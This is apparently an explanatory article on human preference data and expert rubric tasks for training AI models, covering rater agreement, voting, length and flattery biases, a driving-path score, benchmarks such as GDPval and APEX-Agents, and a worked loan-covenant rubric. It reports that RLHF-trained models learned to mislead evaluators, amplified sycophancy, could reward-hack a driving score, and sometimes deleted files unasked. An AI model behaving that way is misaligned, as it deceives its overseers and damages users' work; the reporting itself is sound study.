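OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Choosing at random between two answers would give 50% agreement. If every pair were equally difficult and the raters chose independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of raters in its training data 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, which is about as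 often as the raters agreed with each other.

Experts can agree more often. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 102 researchers to compare answers to questions about scientific literature. A second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. When researchers judged the same pair of answers again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

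People are less consistent when the question is a matter of personal taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the researchers' decision to drop the slight preferences when they tested models seems wise.

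Raw percentage agreement can also be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the others. Researchers often report kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful, but chance alone would have given 74.7%. Kappa is (84.3 − 74.7) / (100 − 74.7), or 0.38, which is poor.

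A high kappa may result from filtering the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The team kept the three judgements that were closest together and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The 0.89 was calculated after this filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often people agree in the first place.

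### Boxes and ratings side by side

A car's position on the road doesn't depend on the labeller's opinion, but there may be no such fact to show which of two sound answers to a question is better. Most of the differences in the table follow from this.

| | Boxes in road scenes | Ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the worker produces | A box, a category and an identity number | A choice, a ranking or a score |
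| Whether a fact settles it | Usually, although the sensors may not have captured it | Partly: facts can show that an answer is wrong, but not which of two good answers is better |
| How far workers agree | Qi and colleagues measured an average overlap (IoU) of about 0.81 between new and published boxes | Ouyang and colleagues found 73% agreement among contractors, and Zhao and colleagues 82% among researchers |
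| Skill needed | Normal sight and practice with the rules | Careful reading for everyday questions, professional knowledge for technical ones |
| How reviewers find errors | They look at other frames, other sensors or a second person's box | They check facts and repeat comparisons, but a disagreement may not be an error |
| How readily a program takes over | Readily for common objects: the program built by Ma and colleagues beat the average labeller in a small test | Less readily: the best model tested by Zhao and colleagues matched researchers' choices 65% of the time |

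The agreement figures use different units, so comparing them doesn't show which job is more reliable. An overlap of 0.81 measures how closely two boxes match, and those boxes are nearly always drawn around the same car. Agreement of 73% means the raters made opposite choices in more than a quarter of cases.

The 65% in the last row is for OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. A much higher score was possible. By the same reasoning as before, if two researchers agree 82% of the time, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would match any one researcher about 90% of the time.

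### Majority votes

Suppose three people label a scene, and each has a 10% chance of overlooking a particular car. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will overlook it only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote removes most of these errors. This works because the car is there and each person misses it at random, but it doesn't help if a bus hides the car from all three.

Now suppose 60% of users prefer a brief answer to some question and 40% prefer a detailed one. The majority will choose the brief answer about 65% of the time with three raters, and about 98% of the time with 101. Adding raters makes the data look cleaner, but it does this by removing the views of the 40% who prefer a detailed answer, even though they made no mistake.

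*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the usual procedure: that each person has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that combining ratings from people who disagree recovers the true signal. The third assumption fails in the example above. The first fails when someone clicks on an answer without any real preference, and more votes can't fix that either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that disagreement can come from an ambiguous question or from different values, and cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

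Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how voting affects a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers that a model without safety filters gave to questions related to gender. Raters' scores on a five-point scale differed for 85.3% of items. Some differences followed social groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

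The team then trained models on the toxicity ratings, and using every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's verdict. This is evidence against voting, but some of the gain may come from having more training examples rather than from keeping minority views, since about three raters per item make the full set roughly three times as large. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal with each other, so training one model per group wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

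A simple alternative is to record how the votes split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the votes for each pair of answers into a fraction, so three votes out of five become 0.6, and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each person's ratings, and compares this with courts, which rule by majority but also publish dissenting opinions.

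Recording the split is not enough, because the policy still has to give one answer. A reward model that exactly fits a 60–40 split gives the brief answer a reward about 0.41 higher, or ln(0.6/0.4). With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a brief answer by about 58. A policy that started out brief half the time would end up brief 98% of the time, leaving the minority barely better off than under a majority vote. To serve both groups, the policy needs information about which kind of answer each user prefers.

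Whether this matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studies a collection in which two experts rating the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule had to decide the "majority" on half the items. Two groups of raters who disagreed on many items still ranked six models in the same order, because individual differences averaged out. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the order with a probability of 0.86. A reward model learns from individual items, so it is less protected from disagreement than a ranking of a few models.

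### Length, lists and flattery

Raters also share tastes that have little to do with whether an answer is correct. Agreement checks can't detect these, since shared tastes raise agreement.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a collection that many reward models train on. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

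The researchers then tested how reward models respond to such features. They rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and for jargon and vagueness more than half the time. For lists the figure was only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. The models did worst on features that people didn't much like but that the models had apparently learned to treat as signs of quality.

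Longer answers are also over-represented among those that annotators choose, and RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight imbalance, according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Correcting for length can do harm, because some questions need a long answer. Two corrections that weakened the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

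The evidence on whether raters prefer flattery is less clear than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how strongly each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The two answers scored the same in the rest. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries.

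The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore correct, which counts against the idea that people generally prefer to hear that they are right. An important exception was Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In Community Alignment, the gap for such claims was −2.3. The two datasets differ in their raters, instructions and user questions, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference.

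A small average gap can still produce a flattering model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a mathematical analysis by Shapira and others. In that analysis, training makes a model agree more or less often depending, to a first approximation, on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than the rest. As a rough calculation from the HH-RLHF figures, leaving out ties, 35.5 against 24.9 corresponds to a score difference of ln(35.5/24.9), or 0.35. With β at 0.1, a policy that gave the more agreeable answer one time in ten would end up giving it nearly eight times in ten, if the answers differed in no other way. In practice they do differ in other ways, and much of the agreement is deserved. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which some kinds of flattery increased after RLHF.

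### Mistakes that raters don't see

Raters can only mark down errors they notice. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. It uses an extended Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much each kind of citation added to an answer's score. Citations that supported the claim added 0.29, irrelevant ones added 0.27, and ones that contradicted it had no significant effect. Users apparently liked to see citations but seldom opened them.

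The researchers who voted in SciArena behaved differently. They tended to prefer answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and to reject those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.154). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analysed the same platform and found that these voters preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. Expertise helps here, although people who ask about their own field may also have a stronger reason to check the citations.

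Training can make hidden errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. As a control, the researchers trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than with the imperfect reward. This is good evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than further training alone, caused the persuasion.

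### Choices without reasons

A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. If one rater picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it is short, both choices are recorded the same way.

The reward model has to infer why one answer was preferred, and it may infer wrongly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs reflecting opposite preferences tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting. Perhaps formatting was the only feature that still correlated consistently with being preferred.

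OpenAI ran into a similar problem with InstructGPT. It asked the model what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors, followed by a list of several. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. The raters presumably meant to reward such answers only when the question was doubtful, but their choices didn't record that condition, so the model also learned to hedge on questions like this one.

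One remedy is to ask raters to explain their choices, which Wang and colleagues required them to do in 10 to 50 words. These notes help reviewers find careless work, and a reward model that writes out its judgement can learn from them. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can't use them, because it learns only from the choices. Raters may also come up with their reasons only after choosing. Writing the criteria before anyone sees an answer, as in the rubrics used for expert tasks, avoids that problem.

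### Better raters and model raters

Many developers have replaced general crowdworkers with specialists. Wang and colleagues required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree and raters of code to have worked as software engineers. They allowed web searches but banned help from language models. Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two demanding benchmarks. The new dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so the improvement can't be attributed to specialists alone.

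Ratings also varied by supplier. Raters from Scale AI, who handled the English and coding questions, mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from a company called Translated, who handled the other languages, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest the companies may have trained their staff differently, though the questions in other languages may also have been easier.

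Experts are less swayed by the length of an answer. In SciArena, the coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. SciArena stripped out most formatting before showing answers to the researchers who rated them, which may explain part of the difference.

A cheaper option is to have a language model rate answers using written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. This makes the standard explicit and lets developers apply it to millions of answers, but Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses human disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values.

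Model raters can be very consistent with one another. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* had three other models re-label 2,400 legal answers and rebuilt the preference pairs from the new labels. The preferred answer stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and switched in only 1.2%. The data therefore didn't depend much on the choice of model, but the labels could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

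Language models used as judges can also have stronger biases than people. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while the model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Written principles may not help if they are vague. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched through 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a model judge reward flattery, such as "supportiveness" and "social harmony". They then trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect considering that the researchers had picked the values that seemed most likely to cause it.

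Developers can also correct the reward model directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that mark the padded or flattering answer as worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### People scoring planned paths

Christiano and colleagues applied ratings to a very simple form of driving as early as 2017, using about 1,300 human comparisons to teach a policy to keep level with other cars in Enduro, an Atari racing game. Waymo's 2025 end-to-end driving dataset covers rare situations from real driving, and raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10, deducting points for faults.

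A new driving model will almost never match one of those three paths, so Xu and colleagues devised the Rater Feedback Score to extend the raters' judgements to nearby paths. It checks where the car would be after 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated path has a rectangle around it at those times, called the trust region. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the trust region allows an error of 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the path at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. Below 1.4 metres per second the limits are half as large, and in between they grow steadily with speed.

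A position inside the rectangle earns the rater's full score, s. Outside it, the score is

s × 0.1^(m − 1)

where m is the error divided by the limit, sideways or lengthwise, whichever is larger. An error of twice the limit therefore leaves a tenth of the score. The program does this for all three rated paths, keeps the best result at each moment, and averages the two moments. If the average is below 4, it becomes 4.

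Suppose a car is waiting at a junction to turn left. The raters gave 10 to the path that stays at the line, and the other two paths drive through the junction. A model's path rolls 3 metres forward in the first three seconds and then stops. At 3 seconds the limit is 2 metres, so m is 3 / 2, or 1.5, and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At 5 seconds the limit is 3.6 metres, so the car is inside the rectangle and scores 10. The average of the two scores is 6.6.

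The score measures how closely a path resembles one that people liked, so it can treat 3 metres past the line the same at a junction where that is harmless and at one where it puts the car in the way of a lorry. A harmless path that no rater considered gets the minimum score of 4, the same as a disastrous one. As with chatbot answers, the total doesn't show why a path lost points. A path with 8 points may have one serious fault, such as breaking a traffic law, or two minor ones, such as needless braking and slow progress.

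The score is still better for comparing systems than distance from the path actually driven. Waymo keeps the ratings for the test scenes secret, so developers can't tune their models to them. According to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), the final result is the average over eleven types of situation, such as roadworks and cyclists, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The systems Xu and colleagues describe in detail all scored between 7.5 and 8.0. Differences of a few hundredths of a point at the top of the table probably mean very little.

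Using the score as a training reward is riskier. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two opportunities for reward hacking. The score checks only two moments, so a policy can swerve or jump between them without losing points. Only the best match counts, so a policy can also learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to copy. The researchers' training version checks the position at each second from 1 to 5. It also combines all the rated paths, with weights that depend only on the raters' scores, so the policy can't change the weights by moving closer to one path. The researchers kept the original score for the final test, so their results are comparable with other researchers'.

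## Writing a task that captures expert work

For an expert task, a practitioner writes a realistic assignment, supplies the documents and adds a way to grade the result. This is often a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that one task. The practitioner decides what a correct answer must contain before any model attempts the task, so grading can catch errors that a rater comparing answers might miss. For example, a rater can pick the better of two loan memos without noticing that both give the wrong figure.

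### Why ratings were no longer enough

As chatbots improved, ordinary raters could no longer judge them. In *Feeding the machine* (2025), a report for The Verge, Dzieza and Field point out that only someone with medical training can tell whether medical advice is good. Scale AI, then the best-known data vendor, asked the start-up Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024.

According to Dzieza and Field, when experts only rated answers, the resulting models often just sounded more expert. The models passed bar exams but invented case law, and passed accounting exams but picked the wrong cells in a spreadsheet.

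OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers were checked by programs. Through this training, they learned to compare approaches and backtrack when one failed.

No program can test whether a legal brief is good, so AI laboratories turned to rubrics. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, containing millions of criteria in total.

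Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, doubts that this will work everywhere. She argues that reinforcement learning needs a single score and works poorly when several values conflict. Demand partly supports her view, since vendors say the most popular fields combine economic value with results that someone can check. Software comes first, followed by finance and consulting. Law is popular too, but its results have so far been harder to check.

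### Four published sets

Laboratories keep most of their training tasks private, but several benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for testing models, show how people write them.

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics written by physicians. In one, the user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. An answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 other criteria.

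OpenAI also built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations. The company accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks, and those it chose had 14 years of experience on average. Each task went through at least three human reviews, and usually about five.

Scale AI's *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law. It required a law degree for the legal tasks. For finance, it asked for a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

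Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It drew on 256 people with an average of 12.9 years' experience, including former staff of McKinsey and Morgan Stanley.

| Set | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | A model, using the rubric |
| GDPval | At least 5 per occupation | 1,320 | None for the main score | Experts, who compare unlabelled answers |
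| PRBench | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | A model, using the rubric |
| APEX-Agents | 256 | 480 | About 1,950 | A model, using the rubric |

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average GDPval task at about seven hours of professional work. The median is only four hours because a few very long tasks raise the average. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks estimated an average of 1.82 hours per task. When other experts did 96 of these tasks from scratch, they took 1.37 hours on average, while the task writers had estimated 1.70, about a quarter too high. GDPval's times also come from the task writers, although reviewers checked them.

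Writing a task's rubric can take longer than doing the task. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it isn't unusual to spend ten hours or more refining one.

### Choosing the work and assembling the files

Task authors can choose tasks from labour statistics or from their own experience. OpenAI started with statistics, selecting the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, in each sector, the five mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. Experts then matched their tasks to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. Starting with statistics makes authors less likely to favour memorable but unusual cases over routine work.

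Starting from experience gives more convincing detail, because a practitioner knows where a job usually goes wrong. Akyürek and colleagues asked experts for questions that they or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam-style questions. Mercor combined the two methods by first surveying 227 professionals about how they spent their time. Lawyers reported spending the most time on research, and investment analysts on financial modelling, in each case about a quarter of their core work.

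The next step is to collect the documents a professional would have. Real client files are usually confidential, so Mercor had its experts act out projects. Each team spent five to ten days on one, with members playing the partner, the analyst or the associate, and one person playing the client. They sent emails, did research and made the spreadsheets and slides the client had requested. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, and 22 of the projects involve only fictional organisations. Using invented companies also means that a model can't have memorised their accounts from the web.

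Most of those files are irrelevant to any one task, as they would be in an office. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents on a later version of the banking tasks, describes figures and conventions spread across spreadsheets, documents and messages. If the task's author supplied only the two relevant pages, the task would test arithmetic but not the ability to find the right information.

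### The brief and the reference answer

The brief tells the model what to produce. A full brief makes grading fairer, while a short one is closer to what a busy manager would write. In one test, OpenAI cut its briefs to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out hints such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, mainly because it had trouble working out the context.

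This suggests that task writers can leave out where to look, since finding things is part of the job, but should state what to deliver. If the rubric requires a recommendation that the brief never asked for, a good answer will lose marks. Akyürek and colleagues similarly encouraged task writers to hint at the relevant country or state, because the right legal answer often depends on it.

The author then does the job, or has a colleague do it, to produce a reference answer. Mercor's experts graded their reference answers by hand against the rubric, which is an easy and useful test. If an answer the author considers perfect fails a criterion, either the answer or the criterion is wrong. In GDPval, graders compare the model's work with the professional's own, which serves as the standard.

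A reference answer can also lead an expert to write criteria so specific to it that they exclude other good answers. PRBench's experts wrote their rubrics directly from the conversation, without a reference answer. This suits questions with several good answers, but it removes a chance to catch criteria that even a perfect answer would fail.

### Writing and weighting the criteria

Akyürek and colleagues gave their experts five rules for writing grading criteria. Each criterion must be correct, test only one thing, be a true-or-false statement on which most readers would agree, and contain everything the grader needs to know. Together, the criteria should cover a perfect answer without penalising the same mistake twice.

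Each criterion also has a weight, a nonzero whole number from −10 to +10. The expert first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within it. An essential point is worth 8 to 10, an important one 4 to 7 and an optional one 1 to 3. Negative weights are for things a good answer should avoid, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

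The rules are hard to follow consistently. One of PRBench's sample tasks is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock without being forced to sell. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to state all four listed steps, so an answer with three gets no points for it, the same as an answer with none. Four separate criteria would have been fairer.

Mercor uses a simpler system, with only about four criteria per task. The criteria have no weights because each one describes something the job can't do without. Together they test whether someone could use the work. PRBench's longer rubrics, with 10 to 30 criteria, measure the quality of an answer in more detail. They also allow partial credit, which matters when developers turn a rubric into a training reward.

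### An invented case: has the borrower breached its covenant?

In this fictional example, Northgate Bank has lent money to Harrow Packaging. The loan agreement contains a covenant, a promise the borrower must keep for as long as the loan lasts. Under the covenant, Harrow's net debt must not exceed 3.50 times its EBITDA for the past twelve months. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what the business earns from its operations.

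The folder contains the loan agreement, an amendment letter from 2025, Harrow's accounts, several months of emails, and a certificate that Harrow's finance director sent on 14 August 2026. The certificate says that Harrow met the covenant on 30 June.

A credit analyst at the bank writes the brief on 21 August. The analyst asks for a one-page memo on whether Harrow breached the covenant on 30 June, with the ratio to two decimal places and an explanation of what the bank can do now.

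Harrow owes £48.0 million and has £6.0 million in cash, so its net debt is £42.0 million. Its EBITDA was £11.0 million after £2.0 million of one-off restructuring costs. The original agreement lets Harrow add such costs back, and the finance director did so:

42.0 / (11.0 + 2.0) = 3.23

The trap is in the amendment letter, which limits the add-back to 5% of EBITDA as it stood before any add-back. That is £0.55 million, so the correct ratio is

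42.0 / (11.0 + 0.55) = 3.64

and Harrow has breached the covenant. The certificate is easy to believe, because its arithmetic is right and it agrees with the original contract. Only someone who opens the amendment will find the error.

Second, the agreement gives Harrow's shareholders 20 business days after the certificate to cure a breach by putting in new money, and the bank can't demand repayment during that time. The reference answer explains both points and adds that the covenant allowed net debt of at most 3.50 × £11.55 million, or £40.4 million, about £1.6 million less than Harrow had.

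| Level | The memo... | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | states that the ratio on 30 June 2026 was 3.64 | +10 |
| Essential | concludes that Harrow breached the covenant | +9 |
| Important | states that the amendment letter limits the add-back to 5% of EBITDA, or £0.55 million | +6 |
| Optional | states that net debt was about £1.6 million above the permitted amount | +2 |
| Pitfall | states that the bank can demand immediate repayment | −8 |

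The conclusion can't be the only essential criterion, because a model that guessed would be right half the time. The exact ratio is much harder to guess.

Demanding repayment too early is a better pitfall than relying on the certificate's 3.23, because it is a separate mistake that could do the bank real damage. A memo that relies on 3.23 already fails both essential criteria, so a deduction would penalise the same mistake twice. A careless grader might also deduct points from an excellent memo that quotes 3.23 to explain why it is wrong.

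The wording of the documents matters as much as the wording of the criteria. If the amendment letter said only "5% of EBITDA", a careful analyst could reasonably take 5% of the certificate's £13.0 million. The resulting ratio of 3.61 would fail the first criterion even though the reasoning is sound. An author who knows the intended answer can easily miss this kind of ambiguity, but a colleague who attempts the task without seeing the answer is more likely to find it.

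Five criteria are enough for an illustration, but a finished rubric would probably also reward a memo for explaining the 20-day period.

### Repairing a vague criterion

Suppose the author's first draft had included the criterion "The memo analyses the covenant accurately and shows good judgement." Most bankers would agree with it, but it is almost useless for grading because it tests two things at once. The grader would also have to work out the right analysis themselves, and two graders could easily disagree about what good judgement is.

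The author repairs it by asking what a reader could point to in the memo. An accurate analysis contains the ratio of 3.64 and the limit on the add-back, which the first and third criteria in the table already cover. Good judgement might mean that the memo "recommends writing to Harrow to dispute the certificate", which a grader can mark true or false.

Authors can also make a criterion too narrow. "Cites clause 4(b) of the amendment letter" is easy to check, but a memo that explained the limit correctly without giving the clause number would fail.

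### Choosing a grader

A program is the cheapest and most consistent grader if it can compare the task's result with the correct one. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses 516 office-support tasks of this kind, such as handling requests to an insurer or a hotel. The model passes only if the final records in the simulated system are exactly right, so a correct decision fails if the model enters it with a non-standard value. A program could check the Harrow memo for "3.64" but could hardly judge the explanation.

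A language model can read the explanation and check it against the rubric. Vidgen and colleagues compared their model grader with experts on 747 judgements, and it matched them 98.5% of the time, a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.96. In PRBench, the model grader's kappa with experts was only about 0.60, but the kappa between two experts was no higher, at 0.59.

The difference probably comes from the criteria. Many of Mercor's tasks require a particular figure, and its criteria cover only the essentials. PRBench's criteria include whether an answer explains a concept or gives practical advice. Other experts considered 93.9% of these criteria valid, so specialists can agree that a criterion is valid and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

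The third choice is to have experts compare whole pieces of work, as GDPval does. Experts can take account of layout, tone and mistakes that no rubric covered, but each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend the human graders. The automated grader was less reliable on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because it was itself based on GPT-5 and models often favour their own answers.

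Expert comparison is far too slow to score every attempt during training, so developers have to score them with a program or a model. The criteria must therefore capture most of what an expert would have noticed.

### Copies of office software

If a task only involves writing a memo, the model needs little more than a folder of files. Many jobs also involve sending messages, updating records or moving figures between programs. For these, the model needs an environment, which is the software in which it attempts the task.

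Developers can't easily train models on the real software. A model in training attempts each task many times, and every attempt must start from the same state and must not send emails to real customers. Some companies, including Amazon, also block most AI agents from their sites. Suppliers therefore build copies. Barber and Denain mention imitations of Excel, Slack, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal, which traders use for financial data. One copy of a spreadsheet program may be used for hundreds of tasks.

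In APEX-Agents, each simulated workplace has nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets. The model can't search the web, so the files have to contain everything it needs. The grading system compares the workplace before and after each attempt, which can expose damage that the model doesn't mention in its final answer. In 36 of 30,720 attempts, models deleted files that nobody had asked them to delete.

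A faulty copy can teach a model bad habits. Suppose the search function in a copy of Northgate's document system shows only the first ten results, and Harrow's amendment letter is the eleventh. The model misses the letter and fails when it relies on the search, but succeeds when it opens every file. Training then makes it more likely to open every file instead of searching, which would be impractical in a real bank with a million documents.

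A copy of an office system can also have the opposite fault and accept input that the real system would reject. If the real system refuses to save a memo without a reference number but the copy saves it anyway, the model can complete the task without learning to fill in the number. A copy may also lack a menu that shows users which values a field accepts. The model then has to guess, and may fail even though its decision was correct. These differences are similar to the sim-to-real gap in robotics.

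One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that builders tend to have an AI write a website that turns out buggy, which makes many environments useless. Companies that make the original software are better placed to build environments because they know how it behaves in unusual cases. Barber and Denain think some of these companies, such as Shopify and Stripe, which have partnerships with OpenAI, probably help build environments or tasks.

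The check at the end also has to be detailed enough. Aakash Sabharwal, an engineering executive at Scale AI, told Dzieza and Field that checking whether an email was sent isn't sufficient, because sending one involves many steps. A model could send the Harrow memo to the wrong person and still pass that check.

### Current scores

Models have improved quickly on these sets. When Vidgen and colleagues published APEX-Agents in January 2026, the best model met every criterion in 24.0% of attempts. By 9 June the best score was 49.6%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon now leads Mercor's list with 82.4%.

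The last figure may not be comparable with the others. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, and the new version, *APEX-Agents 1.1*, has 240 tasks instead of 480. Mercor has also ranked models both by the share of tasks they complete and by the average share of criteria they meet, which is always at least as high. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where Alibaba's Qwen4 Max ranks first with 59.1%.

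Models are less reliable than a single attempt suggests. Mercor (2026) ran each of the revised tasks four times, and the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all four attempts in 56.3% of tasks. In some tasks, a model would make sense of a confusing exchange of messages in one attempt but not look for the necessary figures in another. A bank that has to rely on the Harrow memo will care more about consistency than about the best of four attempts.

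In 2025, GDPval graders judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. By December, Arora (2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*. The latest ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models only with each other, so it can't show how often any of them would beat a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866 points, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,856. Each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the three are effectively tied.

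The best PRBench scores in November 2025 were 0.51 out of 1 in finance and 0.50 in law, falling to 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. These results come from models of the GPT-5 generation, so they are weak evidence of how current models perform.

Task writers can still produce tasks that today's models fail. *DAYJOB*, from another data vendor, Surge AI, has 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, and the strongest model passes 10.8% of attempts. A pass requires 95% of the rubric, so a model could do much of the work correctly and still fail. *Messier* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks, sorted into five groups, and finds the lowest scores in office workflows, where the best agents average 0.57.

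### How much work the public sets cover

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* tries to measure how much of people's work such benchmarks represent. It uses O*NET, which divides American employment into 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each prompt in 29 benchmarks to the O*NET tasks it resembled. Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is.

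By this definition, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations (23%) but only 924 tasks (5%). The occupation figure overstates coverage, because an occupation counts even if only one task in twenty is covered. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Benchmarks concentrate on occupations with large total wages. For example, they cover lawyers' work heavily but barely cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks.

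Mercor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells expert tasks, and a map that shows many gaps helps its business. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, its own paper, advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks. The company does publish its method and calls the results provisional.

Several of its choices also make coverage look lower. The list leaves out benchmarks that the best models have largely solved. It also leaves out those that require only answers or advice, which seems to exclude HealthBench and PRBench. Mercor also limited the number of benchmarks in each field. Many uncovered tasks are presumably physical, so no copy of office software could include them. Private training sets may also cover much that public benchmarks don't.

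How much the gaps matter depends on whether a model that learns one job gets better at others. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning has "a limited generalization radius", so laboratories need tasks for everything they want a model to do. Mercor sells such tasks, so Foody has a commercial interest in this view. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has no such interest, makes a similar observation. If skills carried over as widely as the laboratories expect, their need for human data should fall as models improve, but in late 2025 they were spending more on it than ever.

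## Turning an expert rubric into a training reward

When people use a rubric to test a model, they can interpret the score themselves. In reinforcement learning, a grader model applies the experts' criteria to every attempt, and a formula combines the results into one number. That formula determines which answers training encourages.

### From criteria to one number

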